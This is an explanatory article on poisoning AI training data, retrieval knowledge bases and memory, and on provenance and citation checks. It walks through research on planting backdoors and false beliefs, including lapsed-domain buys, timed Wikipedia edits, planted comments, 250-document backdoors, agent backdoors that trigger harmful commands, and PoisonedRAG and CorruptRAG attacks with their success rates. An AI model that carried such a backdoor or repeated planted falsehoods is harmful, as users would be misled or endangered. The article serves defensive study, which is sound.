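# Provenance and knowledge-base poisoning in AI systems: how users could be led to trust corrupted sources

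## How an AI answer comes to depend on sources

Poisoning an AI system means deliberately placing text where the system will learn from it or look it up, so that its answers change. The systems here are chatbots and search assistants that run on large language models, which are programs that write by predicting one word after another. Knowledge-base poisoning is planting text in the collection of documents that a system searches as it answers, which may be a company's private files or the whole open web. Provenance is where a piece of data came from and what happened to it on the way. The two subjects belong together because a person who reads an AI answer sees a summary and perhaps a few links, but seldom the text that produced it.

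### Three places an answer can come from

A walker might ask a chatbot whether water from the spring in the fictional village of Aldermoor is safe to drink. The answer can draw on any combination of text from the model's training, passages the system fetches after receiving the question, and notes it has kept from the walker's earlier chats.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer has the model guess each next word in an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early guesses are close to random. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and repeats this over millions of sentences until the guesses improve. If travel blogs often call the Aldermoor spring drinkable, these adjustments make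 the model more likely to produce that wording.

A model's weights don't record which page contributed what. By the time a claim has become part of the training data, its citations and sources have vanished, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (October 2026). OpenAI stresses that a model keeps no copies of its training text, but people can get models to reproduce some training passages word for word, as NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

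A newly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on a much smaller, more carefully made set of requests paired with good responses. This step is called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. Developers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly.

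Stored memory is a more recent addition. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) says ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short notes, which the system mostly wrote when a user asked it to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process that writes its own summary of the user from past chats, and the 2026 version relies on that process much more. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. It can also shape what the system searches for, as when a remembered diet narrows a restaurant search. If the walker once uploaded a leaflet praising Aldermoor's water, it may affect the answer months later.

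### How retrieval works

The remaining route is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which the system fetches relevant passages and the model writes from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and their design is still the clearest example of the logic. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A program called an encoder turned each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. The system then handles each question in four steps.

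1. A second encoder turns the question x into an embedding of its own, q(x).
2. The retriever scores each passage z by multiplying its embedding d(z) with the question's, number by number, and adding up the products. Lewis and colleagues turn the scores into probabilities with the rule p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x)), so a slightly higher score means a much larger share.
3. The retriever keeps the k passages with the highest scores and drops the rest. Lewis and colleagues used a k of five or ten in training.
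4. The model receives the question together with the passages and writes the answer.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The walker's question is at (2, 1). A council page warning against the water is also at (2, 1), a forum post recommending it is at (2, 0), and a hotel review is at (0, 1). Their scores are 5, 4 and 1. With k set to 2, the hotel review drops out, and the rule gives the council page a share of about 73% and the forum post about 27%.

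Lewis and colleagues then average the model's output over the passages, weighting each by its share. Suppose the model would write "safe" with probability 0.1 from the council page and 0.9 from the forum post. The weighted average is 0.73 × 0.1 + 0.27 × 0.9, or about 0.32. If someone rewords the forum post so that it matches the question as closely as the council page does, the shares become equal and the average rises to 0.5. This happens without any change to the model or to the post's accuracy, because the score measures only how closely a passage matches the question, not whether it is accurate or who wrote it.

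Newer systems commonly place all the chosen passages in the model's input at once, so the score determines which passages are included but no longer sets their exact weight. Many also search for matching words. *The Web Is Your Oyster* (2021) contrasts embedding search with BM25, an older method that represents a text by its terms and their importance. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes pipelines that rewrite the question, combine both kinds of search, and pass the results to a reranker, a model that examines the question and each passage together and reorders the list.

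Google explains in its guide for website owners that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, use RAG over its ordinary search index and rely on its ordinary ranking and spam-blocking systems. The model also sends out several related queries of its own, so an answer can draw on pages found through queries the user never typed. For example, a question about fixing a weedy lawn might lead to searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals.

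Lewis and colleagues called the model's weights "parametric memory" and the document index "non-parametric memory". They wanted an index because people could inspect, correct and extend it without retraining the model, and they named provenance among the open problems that motivated the work. But because the index is easy to revise, an outsider who can get text into it can also corrupt it easily.

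### What counts as poisoning

Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells the walker that the water is safe. The council may have tested the spring years ago and never updated its page, which is an honest error. Nearly everyone who writes about Aldermoor may run a guesthouse there, which biases the text even though nobody had a chatbot in mind. Or a firm that bottles the water may have published a fake laboratory report so that assistants would repeat it. Only the fake report is poisoning, because the firm meant to corrupt the assistants' answers. Intent often doesn't show in the text, so a filter may have little basis for distinguishing the fake report from the stale page.

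Prompt injection is a different method, in which the attacker hides an instruction in a page, such as an order to recommend a particular shop, and counts on the model obeying it as if the user or developer had written it. Researchers disagree on how to distinguish it from knowledge-base poisoning. NIST classifies poisoning under indirect prompt injection, since both depend on controlling material that a system takes in as it runs. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts poisoned content and instructions in retrieved text in separate categories. *DenialRAG* (2026) separates the two by access, because a poisoner doesn't need access to the model or its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). That distinction doesn't quite work, because hiding an instruction on a web page doesn't require such access either.

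It seems better to distinguish poisoning from injection by what the planted text does. A poisoned passage contains a false statement, while an injected one contains an instruction. *RAGuard* (2026) makes this distinction, using the term "factual corpus poisoning" for passages with fabricated facts, contradictions or corrupted reasoning, but not for hidden instructions. The distinction matters for defence because software that strips commands out of retrieved pages will leave false statements in place. Some attacks use both, and no definition will classify those neatly.

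Poisoned training data can also produce a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A model with a backdoor might answer every question about springs correctly unless the question contains a rare phrase. Testers who never type the phrase will see nothing wrong. NIST distinguishes backdoors from targeted poisoning, which is meant to change the answers to particular questions.

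### Who can write to each place

Almost anyone who publishes can contribute to a model's training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, a token being a word or a piece of one. The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages; the company's own crawling from about March 2013 to May 2026; users' chats, subject to their privacy settings; and material from vendors and hired professionals. Some of the data came from earlier models, so a falsehood one model absorbed could in principle pass to its successor. OpenAI filters the material for quality and safety, which makes poisoning harder, but the summary gives no measure of how much the filters stop. NIST notes that some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and replace its original content.

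Who can change a knowledge base depends on who owns it. *InceptionRAG* (2026) gives Wikipedia editors and people who post on public forums as examples of possible attackers. *DenialRAG* adds private sources, including company wikis, shared documents and material imported from third parties. The likely attacker there is an insider with ordinary editing rights, or a supplier whose files nobody reads closely. On the open web, Google confirms that its AI features can show what people write in blogs and forum discussions, so a commenter can also be a source.

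Some publishers already write for chatbots to read. Columbia Journalism Review describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published more than half a million words in nine days, as part of an effort to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. Businesses do a milder version of this when they tune their pages to appear in AI answers. The line between marketing and poisoning is partly a matter of judgement, but it is clearly poisoning when the writer knows the claim is false.

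The user supplies most of what is in stored memory, but some of it can come from other people, because users paste in documents that others wrote and strangers can send them email. Xu and colleagues therefore count memory as part of the same external store of knowledge as the document index.

### Three meanings of provenance

The provenance of an AI answer can mean any of three things. It can be a record, sometimes cryptographically signed, of where a text came from and how it has changed. It can also mean attribution, an estimate of which training examples or retrieved passages caused the answer, or citation support, which is whether a cited page backs the statement attached to it.

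Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, point out that two research communities use the word "attribution" for separate techniques. One looks for sources that corroborate an output. A test for corroboration, which they take from earlier work, is whether a person could truthfully write "According to this source" in front of the statement. The other community looks for sources that contributed to the output, meaning that they helped cause it. *ContextCite* (2024) applies the same distinction to passages in a model's input and notes that a contributing passage may be one the model misread, in which case it does not support the output.

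Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define a citation as faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. A citation that meets only the first two conditions is correct but unfaithful. This can happen when a model produces an answer from its training and then attaches a passage that agrees with it, which they call post-rationalisation. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, also state that a system can give the right answer and cite a source it did not use.

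In the Aldermoor example, the chatbot told the walker "Yes, the water is safe" and linked to the fake laboratory report. Suppose the system retrieved three pages before answering, and each page passes exactly one test.

| Retrieved page | Record: is its origin as stated? | Attribution: does the answer change without it? | Citation support: does it back "safe"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake laboratory report | No, the laboratory does not exist | No | Yes, in so many words |
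| Council notice that sampling took place in May | Yes | No | No, it gives no results |
| Forum post, under a false name, calling the water safe once boiled | No | Yes, the chatbot then answers that it cannot tell | No, it backs a weaker claim |

A walker who follows the link will find the sentence that the chatbot repeated, and may well go and drink. Citation support is the easiest test for a poisoner to pass, because the poisoner wrote the page to support that answer. Wallat and colleagues point out more generally that a wrong answer may carry a correct citation if the cited document is false. A genuine laboratory record wouldn't prove the answer correct either, because laboratories make mistakes.

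The attribution column is based on running the question again without the page and comparing the two answers. This test is known to be unreliable when sources duplicate each other. If the bottling firm had planted two reports and either was enough to produce the answer, removing one would not change the answer, so each would look harmless when tested alone. Products also give users an incomplete account of what shaped an answer. OpenAI warns that the list of sources ChatGPT displays for its use of memory may not include every factor that influenced a response.

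### What the evidence has to establish

The danger of poisoning depends on four separate factors: whether corrupted text can get into the training data, knowledge base or memory, whether it changes answers once it is there, whether readers notice that something is wrong, and whether records, attribution or citation checks can reveal the corrupted text.

Studies tend to take these up singly, and it is easy to mistake a finding about one for a finding about another. *ToxicRAG* (2026) is candid here. Its experiments assume that the attacker can add documents, and it leaves open "whether a particular deployment grants such write access". Work of that kind can show a strong effect and still be silent on entry. For a single question the parts multiply:

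chance that a reader is misled = P(entry) × P(effect, given entry) × P(no notice, given effect)

As a made-up example, a corrupted page might have a 2% chance of entering the knowledge base, a 90% chance of affecting the answer once there, and an 80% chance of then misleading the reader. Multiplied together, these give the attack about a 1.4% chance of success. An insider who can already edit the company wiki is almost certain to get the page in, which raises the chance to about 72%. Exposing the attack affects these probabilities, so it is not a separate factor in the calculation. Checking records can keep a page out, a warning beside the answer can help the reader notice the problem, and tracing the answer to its sources can help a developer find the page to delete.

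## Training experiments: what planted text does to a model

Most early work on poisoning assumed that an attacker could change the training data, then studied the damage. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) cite a large body of such work in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, but they wanted to know how an outsider would get anything into the training data and what it would cost.

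### Lapsed domains and well-timed edits

The cheaper of the two routes is to buy lapsed domains that appear in datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content. Collections of captioned images are often built this way because storing and redistributing the pictures is expensive and legally awkward. The buyer can then serve a different picture under the old caption to anyone who downloads the collection later.

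Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten such datasets. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, lapsed domains hosted 0.71% of the images, and $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the dataset. The same amount would have bought control of 0.01% of COYO-700M, a similar list. On the day COYO-700M was released in August 2022, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it.

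Replacing 0.00025% of a dataset's images was enough to make an image model misclassify a targeted picture 60% of the time. The team swapped 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained the model on the result. They also bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, answered every request with an error message, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that a malicious buyer could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had done this. Six of the datasets now publish hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal whether an image has been swapped.

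These are image datasets, though, and chatbots learn mostly from text. Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which forbids crawlers on its live site and offers developers periodic copies instead. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if the program that makes the copies reaches an article before then, the bad edit stays in that copy permanently. The program copied articles in a predictable order, so the team could estimate when it would reach each one, usually to within about half an hour. They compared those estimates with 18 months of records on how fast editors undo changes, and concluded that an attacker could get edits into the copies of 6.5% of English articles. The median for other languages was 8.2%. They doubt anyone would reach these figures in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans offenders. They made no edits themselves.

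The share of training data that an attacker could poison through Wikipedia depends on the training set. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) puts it at up to 0.27% for OLMo, an openly documented language model, because Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of that model's data. Newer collections draw far more on the general web. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a later collection from the OLMo developers, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). The same attack would reach about 0.004% of those documents. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the 0.27%, because a count of documents ignores their length, but an attacker who wants to plant a large volume of text would now look beyond Wikipedia.

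### The odds for a planted comment

Graf and colleagues looked at comment sections, where strangers can add text to pages they don't own. Their method, HALFLIFE, splits the chance that a planted comment ends up in the training data into three factors:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

For the first factor they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%. For the second they took stored copies of such pages, replaced the existing comments with planted question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, and ran a standard program that reduces a web page to plain text. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Then came the filters behind Dolma 3. Rules about matters such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, a language check passed 40.4% of what remained, and a quality classifier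 passed 47.1% of the rest, which makes 5.5% overall. So the product is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Across all of Common Crawl, that is about twice as many documents as Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages for 250 to survive at these odds, which is well within reach of automated commenting software.

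That figure assumes the attacker tries pages at random, so nearly 97% of attempts hit a page with no comment section. An attacker who skipped those pages would need only about 6,300 comments. On the other hand, Graf and colleagues' tally of comment platforms shows that fewer than a quarter of pages with comments let people post without an account, and a stored copy of a page doesn't show the spam filters and moderators behind it.

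The two studies also used different kinds of text. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens each and were mostly gibberish, whereas Graf and colleagues measured survival for fluent English. At 37.5 words each, 250 comments total fewer than 10,000 words. Gibberish also survives much less often if the developer uses a language model to rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training, as some now do. When Graf and colleagues rewrote poisoned pages this way, strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, compared with 65.3% for claims that one brand was better than another. The 190,000 figure is therefore a fair estimate of how hard it is to get 250 comments into the training data, but those comments might not have the same effect as Souly and colleagues' documents.

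Whether a comment gets through the filters seems to depend more on the page it sits on than on its wording. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had got through, but survival did not significantly improve. This makes sense if the filters judge whole pages, since a short comment at the foot of a good article barely changes the page's score.

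Anyone can buy advertising space on other people's pages, but this failed as a way to plant text in training data. An ad network fills the space only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl stores the page before that happens. Graf and colleagues found no text ads among more than a million ad slots in the stored pages. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the slots filled, but mainly with separate frames whose contents the browser isolates from the surrounding page. None of the text they could extract came from an advertiser.

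Graf and colleagues worked on stored pages and tested the posting step on copies of the WordPress blogging software running on their own machines, so they posted nothing on live sites. They used the public filters from Dolma 3 and did not trace a comment into a commercial model. Companies such as OpenAI don't disclose how much their own filters remove. The estimate makes it plausible that planted comments get into the training data of an open pipeline, but it doesn't measure how often they get into the data for the chatbots most people use.

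### Why 250 documents can be enough

Zhang and colleagues were the first to poison pretraining and then test the finished chatbot. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then tuned them on clean conversations and human preferences. Three of their attacks were backdoors, meant to make a model respond to a trigger by writing gibberish, repeating private text from its prompt, or complying with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and planted slanted or false comparisons, such as the claim that California is larger than Texas. All except the harmful-request backdoor had a measurable effect after tuning, and the gibberish attack still worked with 0.001% poison.

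For a model trained on a trillion tokens, however, a tenth of a percent is a billion tokens of poison. If attackers always needed a fixed share, larger models would be harder to poison because they are trained on more text.

Souly and colleagues tested that assumption and found it wrong, at least for planted gibberish. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They gave each size about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the 13-billion model read 260 billion tokens. For the two smaller sizes they also tried half and double that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then a run of random tokens.

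The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is roughly the inverse of the probability a model gives to a typical token, so a perplexity of 100 corresponds to a one-in-a-hundred chance. Random tokens score much higher than fluent text. If adding the trigger to a prompt raised the output's perplexity by more than 50, the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest's, yet the effect was about as strong in both.

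A likely reason that the number of poisoned documents matters, and not their share, is that the trigger never appears in clean text. A larger model is trained on billions more ordinary sentences, but none of them contradicts what it learned from the poison. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset some of the dilution.

They found much the same thing in fine-tuning, where they taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger. The formula they fitted to the results was

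attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where the attack success rate is the share of triggered requests that the model complied with, n is the number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones. With 30 poisoned examples it gives a success rate of about 80% in a dataset of 1,000 and 76% in a dataset of 100,000. With ten, it gives 19% and 7%. Dilution therefore does some work when poison is scarce and hardly any once there is enough. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same points, so it would be unwise to push this one far beyond the range they tested.

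### What further training does to a backdoor

The 72 models were base models, which have only been through pretraining. To test whether a backdoor lasts, Souly and colleagues planted one in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The backdoor switched the model's output from English to German. They then trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches.

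Tuning weakened the backdoor faster. Souly and colleagues trained the model on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for the safety training that developers use against harmful output, and the backdoor almost vanished. The test favoured the defender, because these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know what to look for might never include them. Still, Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack that lasts through realistic tuning. The AI company Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes the backdoors as simple and low-stakes, and leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

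A year later Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both open points. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents, which carry out commands on a user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data. The later tuning, which included reinforcement learning on real tasks, was clean. With 0.1% poison, the trigger made the finished agents issue a harmful command, more often in larger models. Without the trigger, the agents behaved normally and scored about as well as unpoisoned ones on capability tests.

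Hu and colleagues used 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, and got a much weaker effect. In a single training run, their largest model issued the command on 1.4% of test prompts, and they counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. The effect could be weaker because the behaviour Hu and colleagues tested was harder to learn, or because their models had been fully tuned. The figure of 250 is best read as the number of documents needed to teach one easy behaviour to a model that had not been fully tuned.

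### A false belief has competition

A backdoor would be little use to the firm that wants chatbots to call Aldermoor's water safe, because walkers don't type secret phrases. The firm needs the model to give the false answer to anyone who asks, however they word the question.

Graf and colleagues tested this kind of poison on brand preferences. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text that contained passages favouring one brand over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then tuned them on clean conversations. For each of three pairs of brands, they used 20 held-out questions to check whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted brand than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

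With 0.1% poison, the 1.3-billion-parameter base model went from 52.5% to 71.5%, a shift of 19.0 points. After instruction tuning, the shift was 2.6 points, which may be close to nothing given how few questions there were. When Graf and colleagues removed the question-and-answer labels from the planted text, the tuned model of that size moved 0.3 points the other way.

Graf and colleagues' figures suggest a more complicated pattern than backdoors depending on the number of planted documents and beliefs depending on their share of the training data. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can convert their shares into amounts of planted text. The table sorts some of their results by that amount.

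| Planted text, in tokens (approximate) | Model size and share of poison | Shift in base model, points | Shift after tuning, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million, 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 104,000 | 260 million, 0.001% | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 260,000 | 65 million, 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million, 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
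| 52 million | 1.3 billion, 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

In the base models, the shift grows with the amount of planted text, almost regardless of model size, until it levels off near 19 points. The smallest model at 0.1% and the largest at 0.01% were trained on amounts of planted text within a factor of two of each other, and their preferences shifted equally. So a false belief also seems to depend on the amount of planted text rather than its share of the training data, at least before tuning. But the effect is partial, as about 520,000 tokens shifted the brand preference by 11 points, whereas 420,000 were enough to make Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish in response to the trigger. Tuning also removed most of the shift, especially in the larger models. The smallest kept about 40% of it at the highest poison rate, and the largest less than 15%.

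Competition from other text probably explains part of the difference. The web is full of opinions on Boeing and Airbus, and each one influences the model's answer. The planted passages have to outweigh them however the question is phrased. No other text competes with a trigger, and a model can learn to react to it without changing its other answers.

Tuning may also affect slanted opinions and triggered backdoors differently. Training corrects a model where its output differs from the training example. Clean conversations call up the model's ordinary way of answering, so they can reshape a slanted opinion, but they never contain the trigger, so training has little chance to correct the triggered response. This explanation is incomplete, since Zhang and colleagues' harmful-request backdoor disappeared in ordinary tuning. In Hu and colleagues' results, documents that stated the planted rule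 as a fact usually left a stronger backdoor in the finished agent than documents that showed an assistant following it. Something close to a belief can therefore last through tuning when it is tied to a narrow situation.

If competition matters, obscure subjects should be easier targets than famous ones. A few pages might determine a model's answers about the spring at Aldermoor, because hardly anyone else has written about it. Graf and colleagues didn't test this, since their brands are all household names. They also drew each model's poison from just 40 passages per pair of brands, repeated many times. A real campaign with thousands of varied pages might influence a model more per token, or the filters might catch more of it.

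### Earlier results on false beliefs

Zhang and colleagues had found that poisoned models still leaned towards the planted answers after tuning, at sizes up to 7 billion parameters. Their comparisons covered 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts. Graf and colleagues borrowed their test and three of their brand pairs, but saw the effect nearly vanish at 1.3 billion parameters. The two teams used different web text and tuning data. Zhang and colleagues also added a second round of tuning on human preferences, which one might have expected to weaken the effect further. The published results don't show which of these differences explains the different results.

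In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a widely used training dataset, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors, but they scored as well as clean models on the standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would not have noticed the problem. Checking the models' output against a database of established medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

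Plenty of good medical text exists to counter a planted falsehood, but the amount varies greatly by topic. Alber and colleagues counted how often medical terms occur in The Pile and found depression, strokes and blood pressure among the most common and the names of specific drugs among the rarest. A falsehood about an uncommon drug therefore has much less accurate text to compete with. Carew, a physician who summarised the study for other clinicians, calls its reliance on a single training collection a significant limitation. The researchers also simulated the attack by putting the misinformation straight into the data, so the study tested how it affects a model but not whether an attacker could get it into the data.

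### From small models to frontier ones

The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. According to OpenAI's public summary, the training text for GPT-6 Astra contained more than 10 trillion tokens, at least 38 times as many. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would make up about 0.000004% of that text. Their results give some reason to expect that the number of documents an attacker needs would grow slowly or not at all, but nobody outside the large companies can afford to train such a model to check.

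The effect of model size also differs between studies. Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger with size and showed no sign of levelling off, so they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded with size once the models had been tuned. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase with size for only one of their attacks, the one that leaked private text. Extrapolating any of these trends to models 100 to 1,000 times larger is guesswork, although there are attempts to derive how the effect should scale, such as *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026).

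Failed attacks on small models are no more conclusive than successful ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their harmful-request backdoor failed partly because the models were too weak to learn it. When the trigger was present, the models often produced incoherent text, which suggests that they had learned part of the pattern but couldn't carry it out. A more capable model might learn the backdoor fully.

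Commercial training differs from these experiments in more than size. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and tuning that gives extra weight to high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues point out that nobody knows how effective poisoning is in that stage. Developers can also inspect their data after the attacker has committed to the planted text, which Anthropic counts as an advantage for the defence. Anthropic also argues that the number of documents was never the attacker's main obstacle, because someone who could guarantee that a single page would enter the training data could simply make the page longer. If that is right, we would learn more about the danger by repeating Graf and colleagues' kind of measurement on the filters that companies actually use than by counting documents again.

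These experiments tested only what a model had learned in training. A deployed assistant often searches before it answers, and a retrieved page can correct a falsehood the model learned in training or introduce a new one.

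## Laboratory tests of corrupted knowledge bases

Most researchers who study corrupted knowledge bases assume that false text can get into them. They add the text themselves, ask the system a question, and count how often it gives the false answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at a security conference in 2025, set the pattern for this work. Later studies have reused its datasets, its test questions and much of its method.

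### Two conditions for a successful attack

The attacker in *PoisonedRAG* picks M questions, Q₁ to Q_M, and a false answer Rᵢ for each of them, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" The attacker can add a few texts per question to the knowledge base D. If Γ stands for all the added texts, the aim is to choose Γ so as to maximise

(1/M) × Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, topₖ(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

Here topₖ(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ) is the set of k passages that the retriever scores highest for the question after the planted texts are added. LLM(…) is the answer the model writes from those passages, and 1[…] equals 1 when that answer is the one the attacker wanted and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is the attack success rate.

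Solving it directly is impractical because computers usually maximise a formula by following its slope in small steps, but text changes a whole word at a time, and an outsider can't see the model's weights or the other documents. Zou and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that a single planted text could meet on its own. The retrieval condition, which comes from the topₖ part of the formula, is that the retriever must choose the text, because the model never sees the passages it rejects. The generation condition, which comes from the rest of the formula, is that the model must give the false answer when the planted text is the only passage it has. The formula doesn't strictly require this, since a text that fails alone could still lead to the false answer when combined with others, but an attacker can check it with any language model, without touching the target system.

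The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question will score very highly for retrieval but contain no answer, while a persuasive paragraph may score below the genuine ones. Zou and colleagues gave each planted text one part for each condition, then tested the parts separately on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. The retriever always returned the part written for retrieval, but that part misled the model only 3% of the time. The retriever returned the persuasive part about half the time, and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. With both parts together, it succeeded 97% of the time.

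On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one article, the persuasive part of the planted text succeeded every time on its own, and the retriever still found nearly all of those texts. So an attacker may need only a false article that stays on the subject, with no special trick to get it retrieved.

The effect of a text that is already in the knowledge base therefore depends on two chances multiplied together:

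P(effect, given entry) = P(retrieval) × P(false answer, given retrieval)

### Five texts among 2.68 million

In their main experiment, Zou and colleagues used 100 questions from Natural Questions and a knowledge base of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. GPT-4 generated a false answer to each question. The team planted five texts per question in the knowledge base, and the retriever passed the five best-scoring passages to the model. The simulated attacker couldn't read the knowledge base, inspect the retriever or query the model.

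When Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers, the attack succeeded on 97% of the questions. Seven other models gave the false answer 88% to 97% of the time. With PaLM 2, the attack also succeeded on 99% of questions from HotpotQA, which has 5.2 million passages, and 91% of those from MS-MARCO, which has 8.8 million passages from web documents. Without the attack, the system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

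The size of the knowledge base hardly mattered. When the team repeated the test with 21 million Wikipedia passages, as many as Lewis and colleagues used in the original RAG system, the attack's success rate on the Natural Questions set was still 95%. A planted text competes only with passages on the same subject, and even a large collection may contain only a few of those.

The planted texts did not change the answers to any of 1,000 questions that the attacker hadn't targeted, and the system retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of them. An operator who checked the system with a random sample of questions would probably notice nothing.

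These success rates are slightly too high, because the researchers counted any response that contained the false answer. In one case, the planted text set its claim in an alternate universe. GPT-4 repeated this, then named the real composer of *The Phantom of the Opera*, and the attack still counted as a success. When the team judged the answers by hand, the success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

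A more serious objection to the design is that when the attacker plants five texts and the model reads five passages, almost everything the model reads comes from the attacker. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, argues that such a test shows whether a model will follow its context, but not whether it can reason about conflicting evidence.

In Zou and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 48% of the time when only one of the five passages in the model's context was planted. The success rate was 76% with two planted passages, 84% with three and 90% with four. Filling the context with planted passages roughly doubled the success rate compared with using just one.

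A single corrupted passage may also be contradicted by only some of the other passages retrieved with it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, examined the top five passages retrieved for 50 ordinary questions without an attack. For most questions, fewer than three of the five supported the correct answer. The rest were about the right subject but didn't answer the question.

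### One document against the rest

Zhang, Chen and colleagues limited their attack, CorruptRAG, to one planted text per question. The text states the false answer and presents the correct one as outdated, to discredit the sources that will appear beside it. One version of CorruptRAG uses a fixed template, and another has a language model rewrite the template as ordinary prose.

On Natural Questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the answering model, the two versions of CorruptRAG succeeded 97% and 95% of the time, compared with 69% for a single PoisonedRAG text. Across three datasets and four OpenAI models, CorruptRAG's success rate ranged from 84% to 98%, and it stayed about the same when the model was given 30 passages instead of five. The attacker must know the correct answer in advance, but can usually get it by asking the system.

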